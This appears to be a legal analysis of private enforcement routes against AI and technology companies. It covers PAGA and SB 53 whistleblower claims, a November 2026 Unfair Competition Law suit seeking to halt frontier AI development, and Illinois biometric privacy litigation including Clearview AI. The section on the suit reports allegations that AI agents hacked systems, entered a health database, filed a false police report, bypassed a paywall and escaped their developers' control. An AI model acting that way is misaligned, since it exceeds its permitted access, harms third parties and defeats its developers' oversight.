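PAGA also limits the effect of arbitration agreements. An employer can send an employee's own claim to arbitration, but the California Supreme Court held in *Adolph v. Uber Technologies* (2023) that the employee can still pursue penalties in court for violations against coworkers.

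Employers complained for years that PAGA produced expensive suits over minor payroll errors. Business groups qualified an initiative for the November 2024 ballot that would have replaced private PAGA suits with enforcement by the state. Labor groups wanted to keep the suits. In June 2024 Governor Newsom and legislative leaders announced a compromise, and the business groups withdrew the initiative in exchange for these reforms:

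- **Standing.** An employee who had suffered one violation could previously sue over different violations that affected only coworkers. Now the employee must have personally suffered each kind of violation in the suit. Employees represented by certain experienced nonprofit legal organizations are exempt from this change.
- **Cure.** Employers with fewer than 100 workers can propose a cure to the state agency. Larger ones can ask the court to pause the case for an early evaluation of the claims and of any plan to fix the problem.
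- **Penalty caps.** An employer that took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving a notice generally owes at most 15 percent of the normal penalty. One that takes those steps within 60 days afterward owes at most 30 percent.
- **Division of money.** The employees' share of penalties rose from 25 to 35 percent.

The caps are a useful alternative to a guaranteed cure period. If the normal penalty is $520,000, an employer that audits its practices and trains its managers in advance owes at most $78,000. An employer that waits for the notice and then acts quickly owes up to $156,000, and one that does nothing risks the full amount. Under a guaranteed cure, the employer that waits for the notice would owe nothing. The drawback of the caps is that a company can more easily dispute what counts as "all reasonable steps" than whether it has produced a missing document.

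### Could PAGA reach SB 53?

The California Legislature put SB 53's whistleblower sections in the Labor Code but did not mention PAGA in them. An employee would argue that this placement is enough to allow a PAGA claim, because PAGA supplies a default penalty, usually $100 per affected employee per pay period, for Labor Code provisions that have no civil penalty of their own. SB 53's whistleblower remedies are also in addition to remedies and penalties under other state laws, and courts must interpret the act liberally.

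A developer would reply that SB 53 already sets out a complete enforcement system, in which covered employees sue over retaliation and the attorney general collects penalties. The attorney general clause only weakly supports this argument, because it applies only to the penalties in SB 53's Business and Professions Code sections. The employee seems to have the better argument, but that argument is inferred from the wording of the two laws, and a court could disagree.

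Even if the employee won that argument, PAGA would cover only part of SB 53:

| Violation | Could PAGA apply? |
|---|---|
| A contract that forbids reports to the attorney general | Possibly |
| Retaliation against a covered employee | Possibly |
| No internal reporting channel | Possibly |
| Failure to post a notice of employees' rights | Probably not, because PAGA excludes most posting and notice duties |
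| A missing safety report or a breach of the safety framework | No, because these duties are not in the Labor Code |

PAGA would be most useful against gag clauses. If a developer put one in the contracts of 200 covered employees, the default penalty for a year of biweekly pay periods would be $520,000. The state would receive $338,000 and the employees would share $182,000, or $910 each. Any employee bound by the clause could bring the case, including one who had never tried to report anything. For a single fired engineer, the default penalty would be only $100 per pay period, so an ordinary retaliation suit would be far more valuable.

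The developer would probably also get a chance to cure. PAGA gives employers 33 days to correct a violation unless the provision violated is on a list of more serious ones, and SB 53 did not add its whistleblower sections to that list. Removing a gag clause within that time might end the case. That would benefit employees who want to speak in the future, though it would not help the public learn what the clause had already kept hidden.

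Legislators could settle the question by stating whether PAGA applies. If they wanted employees to enforce the safety duties as well, they would have to create a similar right outside the Labor Code. An engineer who knew that the company had skipped its tests could then notify the attorney general and, if the office did nothing, sue for penalties on the state's behalf, even if the company had not fired the engineer.

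## California's Unfair Competition Law and the 2026 suit to halt frontier AI development

Private parties cannot sue directly to enforce SB 53's safety duties, so a group that wanted to enforce them today would have to use a more general law, most likely California's Unfair Competition Law. Attorney General Bonta relied on that law when he sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had used it to ask a San Francisco court for a much broader order that would stop five companies from developing more capable AI.

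### Grounds and remedies

The law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three.

| Ground | What makes the practice illegal | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | It violates some other law | Releasing a model without the report that SB 53 requires |
| Unfair | It does more harm than good, or offends a public policy | Testing dangerous agents on an insecure network |
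| Fraudulent | It is likely to deceive the public | Advertising safety tests that the company never ran |

Under the "unlawful" ground, a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of almost any federal, state or local law. "Unfair" is vaguer, and California's appeals courts define it differently. Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Others require the practice to go against a policy found in a specific constitutional provision, statute or regulation. A third group asks, as the Federal Trade Commission does, whether the practice causes substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

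The California Supreme Court has not chosen among these tests for consumer cases, and the choice could decide a case about AI. Weighing harm against usefulness would require a judge to compare a possible catastrophe with possible benefits such as new medicines. If the claim instead had to be tied to a specific policy, the judge would probably turn to SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

A plaintiff alleging fraud under the Unfair Competition Law need not prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. But in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff must have relied on the deception, so a group that never believed a developer's safety claims could not sue over them on this ground.

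Private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law can win injunctions and restitution (the return of money or property that the company took from them), but not damages. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a broker said it had lost a commission of more than $30 million because a competitor bribed officials. The California Supreme Court held that the broker could not recover the commission under this law because the money had never belonged to it.

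Only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties. A judge decides the case without a jury, and the plaintiff need not give notice or a chance to cure. Because the law has no fee clause, a winning plaintiff has to seek attorney's fees under section 1021.5.

Judges have wide power to issue injunctions. They can stop a company that merely "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, which matters to people who want to stop a system before anyone builds it. They can also appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of property or operations under the court's supervision.

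### How voters narrowed standing

Before 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public, even without having dealt with the company. Consumer and environmental groups sued this way, as did a Beverly Hills firm called the Trevor Law Group. Its lawyers took reports of minor violations from a state website and sued hundreds of auto repair shops on behalf of an organization called Consumer Enforcement Watch. They also targeted restaurants. The firm then sent letters offering to settle for a few thousand dollars, less than a small business would have spent on its defense.

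The firm's lawyers resigned from the bar in 2003 while facing disciplinary charges, but business groups had found a persuasive example of abuse. In November 2004, about 59 percent of voters approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" as a result of the unfair competition. Anyone suing on behalf of others must also meet the requirements for a class action. The attorney general and local prosecutors can still sue without showing any loss.

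The required loss can be tiny. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let customers sue over locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts, because they said they would not have bought the locks without the label. Someone who paid for an AI subscription because of a false statement about safety testing could make the same argument. An advocacy group that has bought nothing is in a harder position, and it cannot rely on its members' losses because the court held in *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Superior Court* (2009) that the plaintiff itself must have lost something.

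### Staff time as lost money

In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court gave organizations another way to establish standing. The health insurer Aetna had allegedly threatened to drop doctors who too often referred patients to providers outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours looking into the policy and helping doctors deal with it. Two lower courts held that this was not enough to sue, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

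The association would have paid its staff the same salaries without Aetna's policy. But the justices reasoned that staff time has economic value, which an organization loses when it has to move people from other work to counter a threat. At an illustrative $50 an hour, 200 hours of staff time are worth $10,000, far more than the price of a lock.

The justices limited the holding in several ways:

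- The organization must have a "bona fide, preexisting mission". A group like Consumer Enforcement Watch, which existed to sue, would fail.
- The practice must threaten that mission, and the organization must have spent its resources in response.
- Hours spent on the lawsuit, or on preparing it, do not count.

The ruling settled only who could sue. The association still had to prove that it had spent the hours as it claimed and that Aetna's policy was illegal.

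A later federal decision may weaken *Aetna*. Proposition 64 took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law, and its preamble refers to the standing requirements of the U.S. Constitution, so the California justices drew on federal cases that had accepted diverted resources as an injury. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court took a narrower view of such claims in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, and AI companies can argue that California should adopt that view.

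Plaintiffs can answer that voters adopted the phrase in 2004, when federal courts read it more broadly, and that the California Supreme Court was interpreting a state statute in *Aetna*. A trial judge must follow *Aetna* regardless, so the companies would need to persuade the California Supreme Court to change its mind.

### The suit of November 12

Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities in San Francisco Superior Court. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, leads their legal team. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names only that law in its title and, as the title suggests, seeks an injunction rather than money.

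The plaintiffs begin with the Hugging Face hack and then list other incidents. AI agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The plaintiffs allege that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and that the danger will grow as those systems become more capable.

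The groups want to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most advanced ones as of November 12, 2026, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research aimed at more capable AI. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, by the commentator Hetzscholdt (2026), and EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describe both prohibitions.

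Other plaintiffs have asked for less. In September Florida asked the judge in its case against OpenAI to bar new models without outside oversight. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October also want to restrict self-improving models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a private plaintiff in Hawaii describes asking for a pause based on OpenAI's safety commitments.

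| Who is asking | Companies affected | What the court would order |
|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits | Five developers | No more capable systems, and no AI that autonomously runs research on them |
| Florida | OpenAI | No new models without outside oversight |
| Eight states | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they follow human values |
| Hawaii plaintiff | OpenAI | A pause until OpenAI adopts safety measures that it has called necessary |

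The nonprofits' request is the only one of the four with no condition that would let development resume. A company could escape Florida's restriction by accepting an outside overseer, but the order the nonprofits seek, as described, would last until a judge changed it.

Claims Journal reported that Meta declined to comment on the suit and that the other companies did not immediately respond. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post, found no ruling and no formal response from any defendant as of November 13. The defendants' first filings were not due before mid-December.

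### Whether the nonprofits have standing

The groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address threatened harms from each company's models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). This wording closely follows *Aetna*. The judge will need details, such as which employees did the work, when, and what they would have done instead.

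Those details will probably matter more for some plaintiffs than for others. Public Citizen has campaigned on consumer safety since 1971, so it can easily show a long-standing mission and other projects its staff put aside. The Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, can show that chatbots threaten its mission, but would have to explain why training a more capable model does too.

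The Alliance for Secure AI's mission covers the conduct in the complaint, but a company could argue that the group loses nothing when its staff work on AI risk, since that is already their job. The medical association in *Aetna* faced a similar objection because advising doctors about insurers is part of its ordinary work. It won because responding to one insurer's policy took time from other work. The Alliance could similarly show that it dropped a planned project to respond to the summer's hacks.

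One qualified plaintiff should be enough to keep the case going, but that plaintiff must connect its loss to each defendant. If Public Citizen's staff spent 300 hours responding to the Hugging Face hack, those hours would help it sue OpenAI but would not obviously help it sue Meta. The plaintiffs seem to have anticipated this by alleging harm from every company's models, though they will have to prove each allegation.

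### Which law the companies are supposed to have broken

The plaintiffs rely on both the "unlawful" and the "unfair" grounds, Hetzscholdt writes. They call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny:

1. recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
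4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

No California statute prohibits building superintelligence. Hacking is the easiest allegation to match with an existing statute, because California makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer system without permission. The companies would reply that they did not know their agents would break in, and the plaintiffs would point to earlier escapes as evidence that the companies did know.

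A public nuisance can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law because creating one is a misdemeanor in California. State law defines a nuisance to include anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property. ABC News reported that the plaintiffs make allegations matching this definition, claiming that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems.

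A private person who sues directly over a public nuisance must have suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. If the nonprofits can instead base an Unfair Competition Law claim on public nuisance, the only injury they need to show is the staff hours. The companies will certainly attack this advantage, and they can argue that it gets around a limit that legislators deliberately set. The nonprofits can reply that Proposition 64 set its own standing requirement and that they have met it.

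The nonprofits would still need to show a substantial and unreasonable interference. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing its dangers. Prosecutors in that case could point to lead on the walls of houses and in children's blood. The nonprofits can point to the hacks, but an order against all future progress depends mainly on harm that has not happened. Courts can stop a nuisance before it begins, but they generally want evidence that the harm is likely, not merely possible.

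#### The executives' warnings as evidence

Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs try to supply this evidence from the companies' own statements. They cite Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite a November 10 stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

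A company's own statements are generally admissible against it, but not against its competitors, so Amodei's estimate proves little about Meta. Some of the quotations are also old. In February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. OpenAI could deny that it ever adopted this view.

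The Anthropic filing is recent and official, but companies routinely warn investors of remote dangers to protect themselves from later suits. The 25 percent figure is for the chance that AI goes badly for the world, not the chance that one company's next model causes a disaster. The judge would need an estimate of how much the order would reduce the risk.

Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety failures persuasive but doubts that it justifies the injunction. He argues that the plaintiffs equate incomplete understanding of AI with an inability to control it, although society permits drugs and aircraft whose behavior nobody can predict with certainty. Drug and aircraft makers, however, need a regulator's approval before they sell anything, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Still, it shows that the plaintiffs must prove the available safeguards are inadequate.

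The title of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say* suggests that lawyers were already skeptical before anyone filed this suit.

### Using a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful act

None of the five listed practices breaches SB 53, but a narrower suit could be based on a breach. Suppose a developer releases a model without the required safety report, and an advocacy group asks a judge to order publication, citing SB 53 as the law that makes the omission unlawful. Only the attorney general can recover SB 53's penalties, but the group would not be asking for penalties. Two California Supreme Court decisions support such a suit.

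In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a for-profit corporation sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors. The criminal statute it cited let prosecutors and certain local government lawyers take sellers to court but did not mention private plaintiffs, and Lucky argued that a private company could not enforce it. The court let the case proceed, holding that a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law even if the statute it violates gives private people no right to sue. Under Proposition 64, that plaintiff could not sue today because it had suffered no loss, but the measure did not change what counts as unlawful.

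In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers accused the bank of raising fees without the disclosures that the federal Truth in Savings Act requires. Congress had repealed customers' right to sue under that act, and the bank argued that the customers were trying to revive it. The court unanimously ruled for the customers, explaining that a plaintiff who bases an Unfair Competition Law claim on a violation of another statute is seeking the Unfair Competition Law's own, more limited remedies, not enforcing the other statute. Congress had also left room for state laws consistent with the federal act.

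If plaintiffs can base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a statute even after a legislature repeals its private right to sue, SB 53's silence on private suits should not block such a claim. SB 53's clause on the attorney general covers only civil penalties, and the act preserves rights and remedies under existing law. It also lacks the express bar that the legislature included in the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which says that nothing in that act may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law.

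A developer would also have a serious argument that private plaintiffs cannot base an unfair competition claim on SB 53 alone. The California Supreme Court has said that a plaintiff cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to get around an absolute bar in another law. It applied this limit to insurance in *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), decided on the same day as *Rose*. Private plaintiffs cannot sue insurers under the state's Unfair Insurance Practices Act, and *Zhang* confirmed that they cannot base an unfair competition claim on that act alone. The developer would point out that legislators gave whistleblowers a right to sue under SB 53 but said "only" the attorney general could enforce the rest.

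It could add that private suits would upset the balance of a law under which developers describe their own safety practices. If any group that had diverted a few hours of staff time could sue over what a framework means, developers might promise less in the next version.

The group has the stronger argument, mainly because the court has required an actual bar and the word "only" applies to a penalty that the group would not seek. But a judge who did not want many such suits could find a bar in the structure of SB 53, and neither side can cite a decision on that statute.

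If borrowing works, it would also reach the smaller frontier developers that SB 53's penalties don't cover, because an unlawful omission is enough for an unfair competition claim.

Proving a loss of staff time would remain an obstacle. A watchdog that notices a missing report and hires a lawyer has no loss that counts toward standing. A nonprofit that advises hospitals on AI tools would be a stronger plaintiff if it had to pull two employees from other projects to test the model. Federal judges would probably not treat that expense as an injury after *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, but California judges, following *Aetna*, probably would.

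Legislators could settle the matter in one sentence, either by copying the Consumer Privacy Act's clause or by stating that a breach of SB 53 is unfair competition. Drafters of an AI law that requires pre-suit notice and a cure period should also specify whether plaintiffs can avoid both by suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires neither.

### Would a judge defer to regulators?

Judges sometimes decline to hear unfair competition cases that would require them to act as regulators. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a plaintiff accused nursing homes of providing less than the 3.2 hours of daily nursing care per patient that state law required. An appeals court agreed that the trial judge could leave the matter to the state health department, which had the staff and expertise to check. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), another panel refused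 to review a health insurer's financial arrangements because that would have drawn it into economic policy.

The doctrine did not apply in *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), in which parents sued the health plan Kaiser for refusing to cover certain therapies for autistic children. An appeals court held that the trial judge should not have abstained, because the case turned on what a statute meant and interpreting statutes is a judge's job. A suit over a missing SB 53 report would resemble *Arce*, but the nonprofits' suit is closer to *PacifiCare* because a judge would have to decide how much risk the public should accept in exchange for what AI can do.

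However, no California agency decides whether a frontier model is safe enough to train. The Office of Emergency Services collects reports but does not approve models, so if a judge left the decision to regulators, no one would make it. The nonprofits can argue that the court must therefore act, while the companies can argue that the lack of an approval process was a political choice, because the governor vetoed SB 1047 and the legislature then passed a law that relies on disclosure.

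That choice does not automatically protect developers. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a statute blocks an unfair competition claim only if it affirmatively permits the conduct, not if it merely fails to prohibit it. SB 53 does not affirmatively permit developers to build systems they cannot control. Even so, a trial judge is unlikely to want to set the pace of AI research, just as one might hesitate to set nurse staffing levels.

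### Could a court supervise a halt?

The order the nonprofits seek would require someone to decide whether a new system is "more capable" than another. If a model writes better code but makes more mistakes in medicine, the answer depends on the test. A company could also leave a model unchanged and improve its results by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem. It is unclear whether the order would allow a company to fix a security flaw if the fix also made the model more useful.

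The proposed baseline would also affect competition. If each company could go no further than its own best system on November 12, the leader would keep its lead, while developers outside the case could overtake all five. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded to Florida's motion by calling for policies that cover "the entire AI industry – not just one company". Suing five companies together partly meets that objection, but a private lawsuit cannot bind the whole industry.

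The ban on autonomous research raises a different problem, because "autonomously" is a matter of degree. If an engineer approves a plan in the morning and agents run 500 experiments by evening, a judge would have to decide who directed the research, and the companies hold nearly all the relevant records.

Courts have supervised complicated technology before. The 2002 judgment in the federal antitrust case against Microsoft set up a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code. A California judge could appoint similar experts, who could check whether a company had started a large training run, since such runs need huge amounts of computing power. A limit on computing power would therefore be easier to enforce than a limit on capability, although companies keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power.

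Any order would have limited geographic reach. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that the Unfair Competition Law did not apply to overtime violations for work nonresidents did in other states. Companies could argue that the law also does not apply to training a model in a Texas data center. The nonprofits would answer that executives make the decisions in California. That argument is stronger against OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco, than against SpaceX.

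OpenAI's reported pause in training may make a preliminary injunction against the company harder to justify. After Florida's motion, Pusateri said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until they had additional safeguards, Claims Journal reported. A judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much harm each side would suffer before trial. A pause reduces the immediate danger, though OpenAI decides when it ends. The nonprofits could not claim catalyst fees for the pause because it came before their suit.

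A judge persuaded by part of the case could order less than the nonprofits want, for instance by requiring the companies to isolate test environments from the internet and let outside experts inspect them. The hacks, which the plaintiffs can prove, would justify such an order without a forecast about superintelligence.

The companies would appeal any order that stopped development. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that compels a party to act, but not one that only forbids something. An order to halt development looks like a prohibition, so it could bind the companies throughout the appeal unless a court suspended it. They would argue that an order to abandon work already under way compels them to change course, and so should be suspended during the appeal.

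## Illinois's biometric privacy law and the suit against Clearview AI

Unlike California's Unfair Competition Law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) does not require a nonprofit to prove that it lost money or property before it can sue an AI company. In 2020 six advocacy groups sued Clearview AI under BIPA over its face recognition system, which it had built from billions of online photographs, and they obtained a nationwide injunction within two years. BIPA also lets people claim fixed sums, which has led to some of the largest privacy settlements in the United States. Opponents of private suits over AI cite BIPA more than any other law.

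### Consent duties and the right to sue

Illinois let individuals sue over violations when it passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, though it later left enforcement of its frontier AI law to the attorney general. Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, had recently gone bankrupt. A stolen fingerprint can't be replaced the way a card number can, and according to the ACLU's *Complaint* (2020) against Clearview, legislators feared that millions of fingerprint records would be sold off in the bankruptcy.

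Before a company collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of the eye, hand or face, it must:

1. tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data
2. state in writing why, and for how long
3. obtain a written release

The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data and protect it with reasonable care. BIPA exempts government agencies and their contractors.

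Illinois's biometric privacy law (740 ILCS 14/20) gives a right of action to "any person aggrieved by a violation". A successful plaintiff may recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if they are higher. The court can also award attorney's fees and issue an injunction.

Plaintiffs need not give notice or a chance to cure before suing. Bills that would have required 30 days' written notice, *HB2252* (2023) and *HB4686* (2024), did not become law. A cure period would have been awkward to apply, because an employer that obtains consent now cannot undo the scans it already made of its workers without consent.

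### *Rosenbach* and *Cothron*

BIPA lets anyone "aggrieved" by a violation sue, but few people did in its first decade, partly because it was unclear whether "aggrieved" meant harmed. Stacy Rosenbach sued Six Flags after its amusement park took her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without written notice or consent. She did not claim that anyone had misused the thumbprint. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously held that she needed no injury beyond the violation. Federal courts, however, require a concrete harm. The justices noted that private suits are BIPA's only means of enforcement, and that making people wait until someone misused their data would defeat a law meant to prevent misuse.

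*Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) greatly increased the damages companies could face under the law. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain, had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs and use a work computer. White Castle argued that only the first scan could violate the law. The Illinois Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that a new claim arises with every scan. White Castle estimated that it could owe its 9,500 Illinois workers more than $17 billion. The majority replied that judges may award less than the full amount, and invited legislators to clarify the law.

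Illinois amended the law in August 2024. If a company repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method, that person is now entitled to "at most, one recovery". A similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient.

Suppose a worker scans a finger once each workday, 250 days a year, for four years. That makes 1,000 scans, all within BIPA's five-year time limit for suing. The maximum statutory damages for collecting the data would be:

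| | Before the amendment | After |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, negligent violation | $1 million | $1,000 |
| One worker, reckless violation | $5 million | $5,000 |
| 500 workers, negligent violation | $500 million | $500,000 |
| 500 workers, reckless violation | $2.5 billion | $2.5 million |

The lower figures still give a large employer good reason to comply, because 500 consent forms cost far less than $500,000. A business with five workers risks only $5,000 for negligence, plus legal fees.

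### The amendment in court

Legislators did not say whether the limit applied to pending suits. At first most judges held that it did not, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit*. On April 1, 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it did. The judges reasoned that the amendment changed only what a winner can recover, not companies' duties, and that Illinois applies such changes to pending cases. The lead plaintiff, a truck driver, alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans at railroad facilities. Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026) calculate in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* that his claim could have reached $7.5 million, at $5,000 per scan.

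Lawyers expected *Clay* to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). But the ruling was a federal court's prediction of how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, and state judges need not follow it. No Illinois appeals court had decided whether the amendment applies retroactively when Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* appeared. Federal courts generally hear such cases only if more than $75,000 is at stake, or more than $5 million in a class action. If *Clay* reduces a claim below the threshold, the case may go back to a state judge, who could reject *Clay* and expose the defendant to the larger damages again.

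Duffy and colleagues, who write for employers, also warn that a company may owe more than one sum despite the limit if it collects data by two methods or sends it to several recipients. They add that the amendment doesn't expressly cover violations of the duties to publish a destruction schedule and to protect the data.

*Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports on a class action claiming that Apple's Photos app creates faceprints without consent. Up to 6.5 million people could claim $5,000 each, for a total of up to $32.5 billion. Apple says that it cannot access the data and does not know who appears in anyone's albums. In July 2026, an appeals court left in place a ruling that the case could proceed as a class action.

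### *ACLU v. Clearview AI*

Clearview collected photographs from websites and, without written consent from any of the people pictured, used face recognition to turn them into more than three billion faceprints, which are numerical descriptions of faces. A customer could upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of the same person, often with a name. The ACLU alleged that more than 200 companies had used the system, along with police and other government agencies in Illinois.

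The plaintiffs were the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Illinois affiliate, the consumer group Illinois PIRG, and three Chicago organizations that work with survivors of sexual violence, sex workers, and Latinas and their families. Because organizations have no biometric data of their own, each group sued on behalf of people it represented. The ACLU and its affiliate had more than 35,000 dues-paying members in Illinois, and Clearview had very likely captured many of their faces. After *Rosenbach*, those members did not need to show any injury beyond that capture.

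A group suing on behalf of its members must usually show that no member has to take part individually. A claim for damages can fail this test because each member may have to prove what happened to them. The groups avoided this by asking only for a declaration and an injunction. Two sued on behalf of clients or program participants instead of members, which is a less certain basis for standing. Clearview's motion to dismiss contested the court's jurisdiction over a New York company and the legal basis of the claims, so the case is weak precedent on standing.

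Clearview also argued that the First Amendment protected its faceprinting. In August 2021 Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson agreed that some protection applied but let the case continue. According to EFF, a digital rights group, she held that requiring consent was "no greater than necessary" to protect people's privacy and security. BIPA restricts what a company may do with people's data, so the ruling is of only limited help to a state defending a law that makes AI developers publish information.

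The two sides settled in May 2022. Under the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, Clearview accepted these terms:

- **Private customers.** It may never give businesses or private individuals anywhere in the country access to the database, unless BIPA would allow it.
- **Illinois.** For five years, it may not give access to state or local agencies there, including the police, or to any private entity in the state.
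- **Residents' photos.** Illinois residents can upload a picture to block their faces from search results. Clearview paid $50,000 to advertise this option.
- **Legal fees.** It paid the groups' lawyers $250,000, in four installments.

Nobody received damages. The judge approved the injunctions without ruling on the merits and kept the power to enforce them, according to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022). Clearview also gave up any argument that the groups lack standing to enforce the settlement. Nobody else can enforce it, so its value depends on the groups continuing to monitor the company.

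Both sides claimed the settlement as a victory. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU said the result showed that "strong privacy laws can provide real protections against abuse" (*In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*). Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told Biometric Update that the company was already providing the database only to government agencies (*Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*, 2022). Clearview had told a federal court in May 2020, while defending an earlier suit for damages, that it was dropping its private customers, and the injunction made that change permanent.

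The groups wanted Clearview to delete the faceprints of Illinois residents who had not consented. Clearview agreed to delete its old faceprints, but the settlement lets it create them again for government work, which BIPA exempts. The five-year ban on serving Illinois police ends in May 2027.

### The class settlement

Individuals had filed separate suits for damages, which federal judges combined into one class action in Chicago. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the lawyers negotiated a settlement that gives the class the value of a 23 percent stake in the company. A federal judge approved it in March 2025. The lawyers estimated the stake at about $52 million, based on what Clearview was then worth. The class is paid if Clearview goes public or is sold, but a court-appointed official can instead demand a share of its revenue.

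| | Advocacy groups' settlement | Class settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | Six nonprofits | People in the database, nationwide |
| Limits on Clearview's business | Permanent and five-year bans | None |
| Money for people in the database | None | A 23 percent stake, less fees |
| Lawyers' fees | $250,000 | About $20 million |

The class settlement gives people whose privacy Clearview allegedly violated a financial interest in the company's growth. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the settlement did not restrict what Clearview does, but the judge approved it. A larger cash award might only have bankrupted the company. The advocacy groups' suit did much more for people who wanted Clearview to stop selling access to strangers' faces, and it cost Clearview about an eightieth as much in plaintiffs' legal fees as the class action did.

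### Cases, settlements and compliance

*Rosenbach* led to a surge in litigation. Illinois had 9 BIPA cases in the year before the ruling, 134 in the year after, and more than 200 the year after that, according to a count by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. The largest outcomes include:

- Facebook paid $650 million over a feature that suggested names for faces in photos. Lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15 percent, and roughly 1.6 million people claimed a few hundred dollars each.
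- Google paid $100 million over a similar feature in Google Photos.
- BNSF, a railroad, lost the first BIPA case to reach a jury, and the judge awarded $228 million. He later ordered a new trial on damages, and the company settled for $75 million.
- White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the liability it had warned of.

The White Castle figure suggests that companies rarely pay close to the theoretical maximum, but the maximum still affects negotiations. Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, written from the defense side, complains that plaintiffs' lawyers used the threat of "annihilative damages" to inflate their demands.

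Evidence on compliance is mostly anecdotal. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in late 2021, months after a judge approved the settlement, and said it would delete more than a billion faceprints. It cited wider public concern, so the suit may have been only one reason. Some companies responded by avoiding Illinois. Sony, for example, does not sell its robot dog there because the dog recognizes faces.

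Texas has had a biometric privacy law since 2009, but unlike in Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce it. The office brought its first case 13 years later, in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, which Illinois users had sued in 2015. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than twice what the Illinois class received, though the money went to the state. A determined public enforcer can therefore win more than private plaintiffs, but it may take much longer to act.

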